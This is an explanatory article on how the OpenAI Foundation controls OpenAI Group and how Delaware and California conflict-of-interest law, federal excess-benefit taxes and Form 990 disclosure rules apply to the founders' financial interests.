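# Founders' Financial Arrangements and Disclosure Duties in Nonprofit-Controlled AI Labs

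## How a charity came to control OpenAI

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the business that makes ChatGPT. The foundation appoints the business's directors and can replace them at any time. Some of the people who have governed the charity own stakes in the business, have invested in firms that deal with it, or have made private financial arrangements with one another. American law permits such interests within limits and imposes duties of loyalty and disclosure on the people who hold them. The finances of OpenAI's founders came into public view in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026), so the trial ended without a finding on whether anyone had breached a duty.

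### What a nonprofit corporation is

A nonprofit corporation can sell things, pay salaries and finish the year with a surplus, but it must use the surplus for its stated purpose rather than distribute it to the people who control it. Charities are nonprofits whose purposes qualify them under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts them from federal income tax and lets their donors deduct gifts.

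Under OpenAI's certificate of incorporation of 8 December 2015, which OpenAI submitted to the California attorney general with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the corporation has no stock, and none of its income or assets may ever go to the benefit of a director, an officer or any other private person. A nonprofit therefore has no owners. If the corporation closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose.

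In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. Under OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws, only the corporation's members could elect or remove directors, and the directors were its only members, so the board chose its own successors.

A charity may own a business, much as a university endowment owns shares. Profits that reach the charity must stay there, but outside investors in the business can keep their profits for themselves because the restriction applies only to the charity's money. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to the California attorney general, cites Mozilla, where a foundation controls the corporation that makes the Firefox browser and that has struck commercial deals with Google and Yahoo. Such structures are more common in Europe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy gave the example of Denmark's Novo Nordisk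 Foundation, which controls the makers of diabetes and weight-loss drugs.

A charity's main activities must advance its mission, and it may not operate for private benefit. According to *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, specialists in nonprofit law generally agreed that OpenAI had worked hard to comply, though some wondered whether its size and ambitions exceeded what the rules allow.

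A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or some part of it, and they have no seat at board meetings. State law therefore gives the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, the job of representing them. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, and in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice said that the attorney general's office represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California, where OpenAI operates and holds its assets, also supervises it. Attorneys general depend a good deal on what charities file, and when. In California, a charity must file a registration form within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI reported on its form that it first received assets on 7 January 2016, and the attorney general's stamp on the form is dated 28 August 2017.

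### Gifts, then capped profits

OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, and Sam Altman. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, became research director. Altman, Brockman, Musk and other donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

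OpenAI received far less than that. The tax returns on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page record contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019, or about $130 million in four years. According to ABC News, OpenAI's assets also included a $10 million loan from Altman when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. The loan was off the books by the end of that year, when the charity's total liabilities were below $93,000. In its application, OpenAI told the tax authority that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies and did not intend to play any role in developing commercial products.

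OpenAI abandoned those plans because of the price of computing power. In their 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. They said donations could never have covered such costs. The founders had discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017 but did not agree on who would control it. OpenAI created one, OpenAI LP, in March 2019.

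OpenAI (2019) called the design a "capped-profit" company. It was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit ran the business, while investors and employees, as limited partners, had money at stake but no control. Each limited partner could collect returns only up to a ceiling negotiated in advance, and anything beyond it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the ceiling was 100 times their investment.

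In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after that stake had returned $1 billion. If the stake produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. If it produced $900 million, the investor would keep all of it. The cap therefore cost investors nothing, and the charity's claim on the excess was worth little, unless OpenAI became one of the most successful investments in history. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft was not part of the first round, and Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different caps.

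In 2019 the nonprofit moved assets into the new company in exchange for a capped stake of its own, in addition to its claim to the excess. OpenAI's lawyers say the stake matched the fair market value of the assets, based on an independent valuation that the board commissioned.

The 2019 design also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, which OpenAI said included payouts to investors and employees. A rule of this kind was needed from the start because three of the eight directors in March 2019 (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company, and the charitable foundation of a fourth, the investor Reid Hoffman, had put money into it.

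Gifts almost stopped after that. The charity received $3,066 in contributions in 2021 and $1,611 in 2022. At the end of 2024 it reported total assets of $14.7 million, and its balance sheet alone would not have shown that it controlled a company that investors valued at $157 billion that year.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In 2024 OpenAI set out to change its structure again. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. The Delaware attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October, after news of the plan broke. OpenAI announced a version of the plan that December.

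OpenAI wanted to change its structure to raise money. Its lawyers later told California that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the structure offered no ordinary, easily understood shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, which opposed the change, argued in *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general that nonprofit control over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, was so central to the charity's purpose that giving it up would violate the directors' duty to the public. The letter relied on OpenAI's stated purpose at the time, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had rewritten that statement since its founding in 2015, when its stated purpose was to fund research,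 development and distribution of AI technology.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI withdrew the part of its plan that would have ended nonprofit control (OpenAI, 2025). Its board credited conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, while the Delaware Department of Justice attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it was "just not true" that the nonprofit was contemplating a conversion. That was accurate for the plan as of 15 May, but the objectors had been responding to the original proposal, which Delaware's account describes.

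OpenAI dropped the caps on profit. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less sense with many strong companies in the field. Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead.

OpenAI completed this restructuring, the recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and held 26% of the shares at closing, while Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. Neither attorney general objected, though both attached conditions.

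### Who sat on the nonprofit's board

Much of the argument about the founders' finances depends on who was a director of the charity at a given time. The tax returns list the directors for each year, and OpenAI's announcements give most of the exact dates.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | On the nonprofit's board |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-chair at the launch, later chief executive | From the founding to November 2023, and again since 8 March 2024 |
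| Greg Brockman | Chief technology officer, later president | From about late 2017 to November 2023 |
| Elon Musk | Co-chair and donor | From the founding to February 2018 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Research director, later chief scientist | From February 2018 at the latest to late 2023 |

Brockman probably became a director in the last four months of 2017. He is not among the directors on the California registration form of August 2017, but ProPublica lists him as a director on the return for that year, and OpenAI (2018) named him as a board member on 20 February 2018. He had held a senior job at the charity since its launch.

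In the February 2018 announcement, OpenAI also said Musk was leaving to avoid a future conflict of interest, since Tesla was doing more AI work of its own. While fighting his lawsuit, OpenAI later published a timeline in which he resigned after a dispute over control. According to the timeline, OpenAI rejected his terms for a for-profit company in September 2017, and in January 2018 he said OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI had made only the first public when he left.

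In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed both him and Brockman as directors. Sutskever, one of the directors who voted Altman out, testified that his concerns went back about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, and he soon returned as chief executive, with Brockman as president, but neither immediately regained his board seat. OpenAI's 2023 tax return reported that the charity had three voting directors at the end of the year, all independent, which rules out Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. OpenAI (2024) announced Altman's return to the board on 8 March 2024. Unlike Brockman, he still sits on it, alongside seven directors whom OpenAI describes as independent.

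### Why loyalty matters more in a charity

Few of OpenAI's competitors are controlled by a charity. Neither Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, nor Musk's xAI has a charitable parent, and Google and Meta develop AI inside ordinary shareholder-owned companies. The Allen Institute for AI is a nonprofit research institute, but it does not control a business anywhere near OpenAI's scale.

Directors of any corporation owe it fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in the interest of another person or purpose instead of their own. One of these, the duty of loyalty, forbids directors from putting personal gain before the organisation's interest. In a company, shareholders who suspect disloyalty have money at stake and can use their votes. A charity has no shareholders, so it relies on its directors to police themselves and one another, with more distant oversight from an attorney general.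 OpenAI Group has shareholders, but they bought shares in the business and have no particular reason to watch over the charity's interest in it.

According to Local News Matters, Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in the for-profit was worth close to $30 billion, that he had invested no money to get it, and that he owed fiduciary duties to the nonprofit. Musk's lawyer argued that having this fortune was itself a breach of those duties. Brockman replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth as much as $200 billion and had made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world.

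OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), made a similar case for the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*, arguing that the charity's shares become more valuable as the company succeeds. This reasoning applies to any decision that raises the value of the whole company. It does not resolve how to divide the company between the charity and everyone else, or whether to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons. It also does not help when OpenAI buys from a firm in which one of its leaders has invested, since that leader may benefit if OpenAI overpays.

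## How the law tests a leader's conflict of interest

A charity may do business with its own leaders. It can buy from a firm a director has invested in, or pay a board member a salary. State law protects such deals if the leader and the board meet certain conditions. Federal tax law penalises insiders who take more from a charity than they give in return.

### The duties of care, loyalty and obedience

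The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and decide with reasonable diligence. A board that signs a large contract without asking about the price may breach this duty even if no director gains anything. Delaware courts generally find a breach only where directors were grossly negligent. Delaware also lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for breaching the duty of loyalty. People who challenge a board's decision therefore have good reason to look for a conflict of interest.

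Lawyers disagree about whether a charity's directors also owe a duty of obedience, which would bind them to its stated purpose. Supporters point out that directors who are careful and gain nothing could still spend a cancer charity's money on an opera house. Others reply that loyalty to a charity already includes loyalty to its purpose, and that a separate duty could keep a board from adapting when circumstances change. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged a charity's directors by the standards of corporate law, but said that people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Not for Private Gain relied on a duty of this kind to oppose OpenAI's original restructuring plan, and also argued that the plan would exceed the nonprofit's legal powers.

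The California Code limits directors' personal liability under such a duty. Directors who act in good faith and with proper care are not personally liable, even for decisions that "exceed or defeat" the charity's purpose, unless self-dealing was involved. A court could still block the decision.

Charitable trust law can also hold a board to its purpose by restricting how it uses the charity's property. A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders argued in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that all of OpenAI's assets are held in charitable trust for the purposes OpenAI had when it received them. On this view, OpenAI could not drop its founding commitment to open-source technology and then use its older assets for the revised mission. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the nonprofit's charitable assets consist mainly of its stakes in the business, and that it had never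 diverted them.

Musk made a narrower claim that he had given his own gifts, about $38 million, on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and open source. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was the judge, found enough evidence on both sides to leave the question of Musk's terms for trial. The trial did not resolve it, because the verdict was that he had sued too late.

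### Directors, officers, founders and donors

Directors and officers both owe duties of care and loyalty to their corporation. Delaware's statute on conflicted deals covers both, while California's covers only deals in which a director has an interest. A California court would therefore judge an officer without a board seat under general fiduciary law. California's statute could apply to Brockman's interest in a deal only if the deal was made while he was on the nonprofit's board, from about late 2017 to November 2023.

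Since 2019, a person's duties have also depended on which part of OpenAI they work for. The nonprofit moved all its employees to the for-profit business after creating it, and an officer of a subsidiary owes duties first to the subsidiary. OpenAI dealt with this by contract. *Not for Private Gain* says that, before the recapitalization, the operating company had changed its fiduciary duties to match the nonprofit's and put the mission first. Since the recapitalization, the business's directors have instead had the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation.

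Founding a charity or giving it money does not by itself create a fiduciary duty to it. After leaving OpenAI's board, Musk kept paying for its office space as a donor until September 2020.

Outsiders can be liable if they knowingly help a director or officer breach a duty. Musk made this claim against Microsoft, and under California law he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach and gave substantial help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim go to trial, partly because of a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans.

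### Testing a conflicted deal

Delaware's main rule on deals in which a director or officer has a conflict of interest is section 144 of its General Corporation Law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025. According to Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025), the old section did not address the fiduciary standards for these deals, which judges had developed case by case. Under the Delaware State Senate's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), directors and officers do not face damages or a court order because of a conflict if informed, disinterested directors approved the deal, or if the deal was fair. Companies with shareholders can rely on a vote of disinterested shareholders instead.

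Section 144 applies to nonprofits through section 114, which *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) calls a "translator" provision. Section 114 converts rules about stockholders into rules about members. But the Delaware Code's *§ 114. Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) removes the shareholder-vote option for nonprofits. A members' vote would have added nothing at OpenAI under its 2016 bylaws, because the members and directors were the same people.

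California's rule, in the California Corporations Code's *Corporations Code Section 5233*, is stricter. Unless the attorney general or a court approves the deal, the directors who defend it generally have to establish all of the following:

- The charity entered into the deal for its own benefit.
- The terms were fair and reasonable to the charity.
- The board approved the deal in advance, knowing the material facts.
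- The charity could not have obtained a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or the board reached that conclusion in good faith after a reasonable investigation.

Delaware therefore accepts either informed approval or fairness, while California normally requires both.

A court first examines the leader's interest. In Delaware, a director's interest is material if it brings a benefit that the corporation and its stockholders do not generally share, and that would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. A family, financial or professional relationship with someone who has a material interest can also disqualify a director. If one director gives another a stake in a personal investment, section 144 does not apply to the gift itself, because the charity is not a party to it. But the recipient may no longer be disinterested when the board votes on a deal that would benefit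 the giver.

Section 5233 applies to a director's "material financial interest" and has no similar rule about relationships. It exempts board decisions that set a director's pay, and deals that the interested director did not know about if they are worth no more than $100,000 or 1% of the charity's gross receipts for the previous year, whichever is less. A milder rule, section 5234 of the California Corporations Code, covers deals with another organisation that merely shares a director with the charity. Full disclosure and a good-faith vote that does not depend on the shared director are enough to protect those deals.

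Delaware's statute expressly covers deals that a corporation's subsidiaries make, while California's section 5233 covers deals to which the charity itself is a party. The for-profit business makes most of OpenAI's commercial deals, so section 5233 may not cover its purchases from a leader's firm.

Next, the board must know the material facts about the deal and the leader's interest in it. In Delaware, these facts include any part the leader played in starting or negotiating the deal, and every member of the deciding board or committee must know them. A director who reveals that he owns shares in a supplier, but not that he proposed the contract, may not have disclosed enough.

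Under Delaware law, a majority of the disinterested directors must then approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it.

In California, a majority of all directors in office must approve a deal, and the votes of directors with an interest in it do not count. On a board of eight with three interested members, three of the other five could approve a deal in Delaware, but all five would have to agree in California. If four of the eight had an interest, the other four could not reach the required five votes, and the deal would need approval from the attorney general or a court. California also generally requires the full board, rather than a committee, to vote.

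Neither statute requires an interested director to leave the room, and both let that director count toward a quorum. An organisation that wants full recusal has to write it into its own rules.

If Delaware directors cannot rely on informed approval, they must show that the deal meets the "entire fairness" standard. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this as an exacting test of both fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing concerns how the deal came about, including who proposed it, who negotiated it and what the board knew. Fair price concerns the deal's economic terms. Skadden (2025) notes that the official synopsis of the 2025 amendments ties the statute's fairness requirement to this established test.

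OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets to its for-profit company shows why both parts of the test matter. OpenAI cites an independent valuation, but a valuation alone cannot establish whether the parties negotiated the terms at arm's length. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* urged California to examine that question.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when there is little evidence. Delaware courts ordinarily presume that directors acted properly, and a challenger must prove otherwise. Under the entire fairness standard, the defendants usually have to prove that the deal was fair. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, a Delaware judge found that the defendants had not proved the fairness of Musk's pay plan at Tesla, which was 250 times larger than the median plan at comparable companies. The Delaware Supreme Court later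 reversed the cancellation of the plan, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package*.

Suppose a charity buys $10 million of equipment at the market price from a director's firm, and the director says nothing about his stake. In Delaware he cannot rely on the board's approval, but he can still escape liability by proving the deal was fair. His silence would count against him when the court considers whether there was fair dealing.

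In California, a market price would not protect a leader if the board did not know the facts. A court could make him hand over his profits or compensate the charity for its losses, and could add punitive damages for fraud or malice. It would also consider his good faith and any benefit to the charity, so he might owe little for a fair but undisclosed deal.

Delaware's new rules also apply to deals made before the rules were adopted. The only exception is for court proceedings already pending on 17 February 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Musk sued in August 2024, so the amendments did not apply to his case, but they would apply to a new case about the same events.

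### Which state's law governs OpenAI

OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware but has always run it from California. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations between a corporation and its directors, which favours Delaware law. Section 5233 also belongs to the Nonprofit Public Benefit Corporation Law, one of three parts of California's separate nonprofit code (Runquist, 2014). California wrote that law mainly for corporations formed in the state.

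The petitioners proposed that Delaware law govern matters such as bylaws and board meetings, and that California law govern the charitable trust, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California. In their May 2025 reply, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general.

In Musk's lawsuit, in the dispute over OpenAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI argued that section 5142 of California's code, which covers breaches of charitable trust, did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. She reasoned that the internal affairs doctrine gives way when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction, and that OpenAI's assets, main office and alleged breaches were all in California.

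Musk and Shivon Zilis, a member of the nonprofit until 2023, brought a claim under section 5233 on the nonprofit's behalf. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) dismissed the claim because neither was entitled to sue. The judge did not examine OpenAI's conflicted deals, so her ruling did not establish that section 5233 governs them.

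A director's loyalty to the corporation is a standard example of an internal affair, so the case for applying Delaware law is stronger for conflicted deals than for a charitable trust. The judge's reasoning could still support applying California's rule if a deal moved charitable assets out of the nonprofit. The choice of law matters most when a deal was fair but undisclosed, because only Delaware law would protect the director.

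### The federal tax on excess benefits

Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code applies no matter which state's corporate law governs. It taxes excess benefit transactions, in which a charity gives an insider more than it receives in return. The insider pays the tax personally.

The code calls an insider a "disqualified person", meaning anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal. Voting directors, chief executives and chief financial officers qualify automatically, as do their close relatives and businesses in which insiders together hold more than 35%. For other people, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs the facts and counts founding the charity or giving it large sums as evidence of influence.

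So a founder who owes no fiduciary duty may still face this tax. Under the five-year rule, Musk remained an insider until February 2023, and Brockman will remain one until at least November 2028.

The tax also covers benefits that a charity provides through a company it controls. For a company with shares, control means owning more than half of its stock, by votes or by value. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's shares at the recapitalization, but it alone appoints the directors. Whether the tax covers benefits from the Group could therefore depend on how the IRS counts the Foundation's votes.

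An insider's pay is reasonable if similar organisations, including for-profit companies, would ordinarily pay as much for similar work. That standard permits very high pay in AI, where companies compete fiercely for staff.

If a charity pays its chief executive $3 million for work worth $2 million, the excess is $1 million. The executive owes a first-tier tax of 25% of the excess and must also return the $1 million with interest. If the executive does not return it before the IRS formally notifies them of the tax or assesses it, they generally also owe a second-tier tax of 200% of the excess.

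| What the chief executive owes, before interest | Corrects the deal in time | Does not correct it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment to the charity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| First-tier tax (25%) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Second-tier tax (200%) | None | $2,000,000 |
| Total | $1,250,000 | $3,250,000 |

Directors and officers who knowingly approved the excess owe a 10% tax on it, unless they had reasonable cause and did not act wilfully. That would be $100,000 in this example, but the law caps their combined tax at $20,000 per deal. The board members who agreed to the pay therefore have far less at stake than the executive who received it.

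A board can earn a presumption that a deal's terms are reasonable. People without a conflict of interest must approve the deal in advance, rely on data about what comparable organisations pay, and record their reasons by the next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later. The IRS then needs enough contrary evidence to rebut the board's data. An undisclosed interest can remove this protection, because someone with a conflict may have taken part in the approval.

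A charity that serves private interests too much can also lose its tax exemption. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, OpenAI restructuring plans that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 included removing the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

The petitioners alleged in 2025 that OpenAI was already violating the terms of its exemption. OpenAI's lawyers answered that employees and investors may gain from work that advances the charity's mission. They also noted that the California attorney general's office had called such questions a matter for the IRS.

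### Public charity or private foundation

Federal law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, most often by drawing enough of its support from the public. A typical private foundation gets its money from one person, family or company. Section 4958 applies to public charities, while private foundations face stricter rules on insider deals and business holdings.

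Section 4941 of the tax code bans most deals between a private foundation and its insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation, such as an insider selling it a building at half price. The foundation may pay insiders reasonable sums for personal services that its charitable work requires. It may also borrow from them, but only without interest and for charitable purposes. Altman's early loan to OpenAI would have had to meet those terms if the nonprofit had been a private foundation.

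Section 4943 generally bars a private foundation and its insiders from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if an unrelated party effectively controls the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess holdings, and 200% if it does not dispose of them in time. An exception covers businesses that a foundation owns outright and that give all their profits to charity, but OpenAI Group would not qualify because it has outside investors. If the Foundation were a private foundation, its 26% stake and its power to appoint every director would therefore expose it to these taxes.

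OpenAI's nonprofit is a public charity, though it is called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's lawyers told California that the founders had chosen to make it a public charity. The nonprofit also filed a Form 990 for 2018, whereas private foundations file Form 990-PF.

A nonprofit can lose its public charity status, however. The usual tests measure public support over five years, and investment income does not count as public support. Gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit had almost stopped by 2021, so ordinary donations in 2021 and 2022 would have done little to help it qualify.

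## What leaders must disclose, and to whom

No American law makes a charity's leaders publish a full account of their finances. They must disclose different things to fellow directors, the tax authority, state regulators and, if the business sells shares to the public, investors. Most of these rules bind the organisation rather than the individual. A leader who withholds a financial interest from colleagues can therefore cause the charity to unknowingly file an inaccurate return.

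### Fellow directors

A director who wants the protection of board approval has to disclose an interest in a deal before the board votes on it. But neither Delaware's conflict statute nor California's requires directors to give the board a standing list of their investments.

California requires nonprofits formed in the state to send their directors and members a yearly statement of insider deals worth more than $50,000, including deals their subsidiaries made. OpenAI formed its nonprofit in Delaware, so this rule may not apply to it.

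Many charities fill the gap with a conflict-of-interest policy and a yearly questionnaire. Directors can also check the charity's records. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave its directors, as members, inspection rights under Delaware law. The records would show a contract with a colleague's firm, but not necessarily who owned the firm.

### The tax authority and the public

Charities with at least $200,000 in revenue or $500,000 in assets generally file Form 990 with the IRS every year, and an officer signs it under penalty of perjury. Smaller charities can file a shorter form or, if they take in less than $50,000, a brief electronic notice, according to ProPublica. A charity must give a copy of its Form 990 to anyone who asks, though a public charity may black out its donors' names. A charity whose year ends in December must file by 15 May but can get an automatic extension to mid-November. Altman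 signed OpenAI's Form 990 for 2024 on 17 November 2025, the last day of the extended period, so the public might not have learned of a deal made in January 2024 until 22 months later.

Part VI of the form covers governance. On line 2, the charity reports whether any of its officers, directors or key employees (highly paid staff with wide authority) had a family or business relationship with one another. Under the IRS's instructions, two people have a business relationship if any of these held during the year:

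- One of them worked for the other, or for an outside organisation that the other helped run or owned more than 35% of.
- They did more than $10,000 of business with each other, other than on ordinary terms open to the public.
- Both were directors, officers or owners of more than 10% of the same business or investment entity.

A charity that answers yes must name the people, but it need only write "business relationship" beside their names. It need not report a relationship it could not discover through reasonable effort, such as a yearly questionnaire. If a leader leaves a relationship off the questionnaire, the charity can answer no without breaking the rules itself.

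On line 12, the charity reports whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether leaders must disclose their interests every year, and how it enforces compliance. The tax code does not require such a policy, so a charity can answer no without penalty.

In Part VII of Form 990, the charity lists every current officer and director, whatever their pay, along with its key employees and up to five other staff who received more than $100,000. It must include pay from related organisations, which for OpenAI means the for-profit business. Schedule J gives more detail on anyone whose total pay exceeded $150,000, and on some former leaders.

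Line 5 of Part VII requires the charity to report whether anyone on the list received compensation from an unrelated organisation or individual for services to the charity. Suppose a wealthy donor privately adds $200,000 a year to a research director's salary. The director would depend on the donor, but the charity's accounts would show only a modest salary. If the charity knows of the arrangement, it must answer yes, identify the payer on Schedule J and count the money as pay, even if the donor calls it a gift. The rule does not apply when a company lends an employee to the charity and keeps paying the usual salary, as long as the company does not treat the salary as a charitable contribution.

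The answer to line 5 depends on what the payment was for. If one leader gives another a stake in a private investment, it counts if it is a reward for work at the charity, but not if it is a reward for help with outside investments. A reader of the return cannot tell whether a "no" means there was no payment, the payment was for something else, or the charity did not know.

Schedule L covers deals between a charity and its insiders, who include founders and large donors. The charity must report excess benefit transactions and insider loans of any size. It must report an ordinary business deal if payments under that deal exceed the greater of $10,000 or 1% of its revenue, or if its total payments to that insider exceed $100,000 in a year. In 2018, when OpenAI's revenue was about $50 million, a single $80,000 purchase from a director would have fallen below both limits. On the 2024 form, a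 firm counts as an insider only if insiders and their families together control more than 35% of it.

Schedule R lists related organisations and the charity's transactions with them. It does not cover deals between those organisations and the charity's leaders, and the business-deal part of Schedule L covers only the charity's own deals. If OpenAI's business bought computing power from a firm that a director owned outright, the purchase would normally appear on neither schedule. It could still reduce the number of independent directors reported in Part VI, because the IRS does not count directors as independent if they had large enough dealings with a related organisation.

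The penalties for an incomplete or incorrect return are small. For a charity with gross receipts of up to about $1 million, the basic fine is $20 a day, capped at the lesser of $10,000 or 5% of gross receipts, before adjustments for inflation. OpenAI's nonprofit would be in this group, with gross receipts of $691,271 in 2024, even though it controls one of the world's most valuable companies. The charity pays the fine, not the leader who withheld the information, but anyone who knowingly signs a false return can face criminal charges.

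### How OpenAI answered

Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, has OpenAI's answers for 2016. Its *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* has the answers for 2018.

| Subject of the question | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflict-of-interest policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly disclosure of leaders' interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Family or business relationships among leaders | No | No | No |
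| Outside pay for work at the charity | No | No | No |
| Excess benefit transactions | No | No | No |
| Business deals between the charity and insiders | No | No | No |
| Insider loans | Yes | No | No |

ProPublica marks the returns for 2016 and 2017, but none since, as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions. Its 2017 summary omits the answers to the governance questions. The 2018 return shows that the charity owed $3,006,575 to officers, directors or key employees at the start of that year and nothing at the end.

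OpenAI's answer of "no" about relationships in 2018 covered Altman and Brockman, who were both directors that year. By 2024 OpenAI listed Brockman only as a former director and president. Whether OpenAI should have reported the 2017 stake in Altman's family office depends on the terms of the stake and on what the charity knew, so these answers do not settle it.

The 2016 insider loan came from Altman, who lent the charity $3.75 million for its operations under a written agreement that the board or a committee approved. The return also records a non-cash gift of $3,784,637, which the charity valued at "Loan Balance". The gift exceeds the loan by $34,637, exactly the interest expense that the charity reported for the year. Altman therefore appears to have forgiven the loan and the interest, although the public copy omits the donor's name. ABC News, citing OpenAI's application for tax exemption,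 had reported a much larger loan of $10 million. Altman may have lent less than he had offered, but the return gives no reason for the difference.

OpenAI's returns reveal much less about its founders' wealth. For 2024 OpenAI reported pay, excluding benefits, of $65,638 for Altman, $240,176 for Brockman and $108,149 for Sutskever, all from related organisations. These figures come from tax forms for wages and fees, which do not capture the rising value of a stake in the business, such as the one Brockman testified was worth close to $30 billion.

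OpenAI reported on Schedule J that three of the twelve people it listed took part in an equity plan in 2024. They held profits interests, which entitle them to a share of a partnership's future growth. OpenAI noted that the interests had a liquidation value of zero when it granted them. The IRS instructs charities to name the people in such plans and give the amounts, but OpenAI did neither.

OpenAI counted eight of the nonprofit's nine directors as independent in 2024. All eight received fees from the for-profit side, ranging from $53,494 for Zico Kolter to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers. The IRS's definition allows this because reasonable board fees do not end a director's independence.

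OpenAI's account of how it enforced its conflict-of-interest policy became more specific between 2018 and 2024. Its *Schedule O* for 2018 says that the chief operating officer reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions. By 2024 they had to complete a disclosure form every year, and the board's audit committee oversaw the policy. In 2018 OpenAI offered the public its governing documents, conflict policy and financial statements on request, but in 2024 it released no documents "except as required by law".

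In its 2024 return, OpenAI reported that it followed a written policy or procedure for evaluating joint ventures with taxable companies, but then explained that it had no written joint venture policy for its for-profit subsidiaries. It described other safeguards, including a rule that contracts with the charity must be on arm's-length terms or better for the charity. That rule does not cover contracts between the business and a leader's firm.

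On Schedule R, OpenAI listed thirteen related entities but didn't give the charity's percentage ownership of any of them. It described the charity's stake in the capped-profit companies as a "small investment interest" and mentioned the charity's right to profits above the caps. The only transactions it reported with these entities were services they provided, shared facilities, and reimbursements they paid to the charity.

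### State charity regulators

California's attorney general keeps a public registry of charities, which OpenAI joined about a year and a half late. On the registration form, OpenAI had to name its directors and officers, describe its activities and attach its founding documents. The form had no questions about leaders' financial interests.

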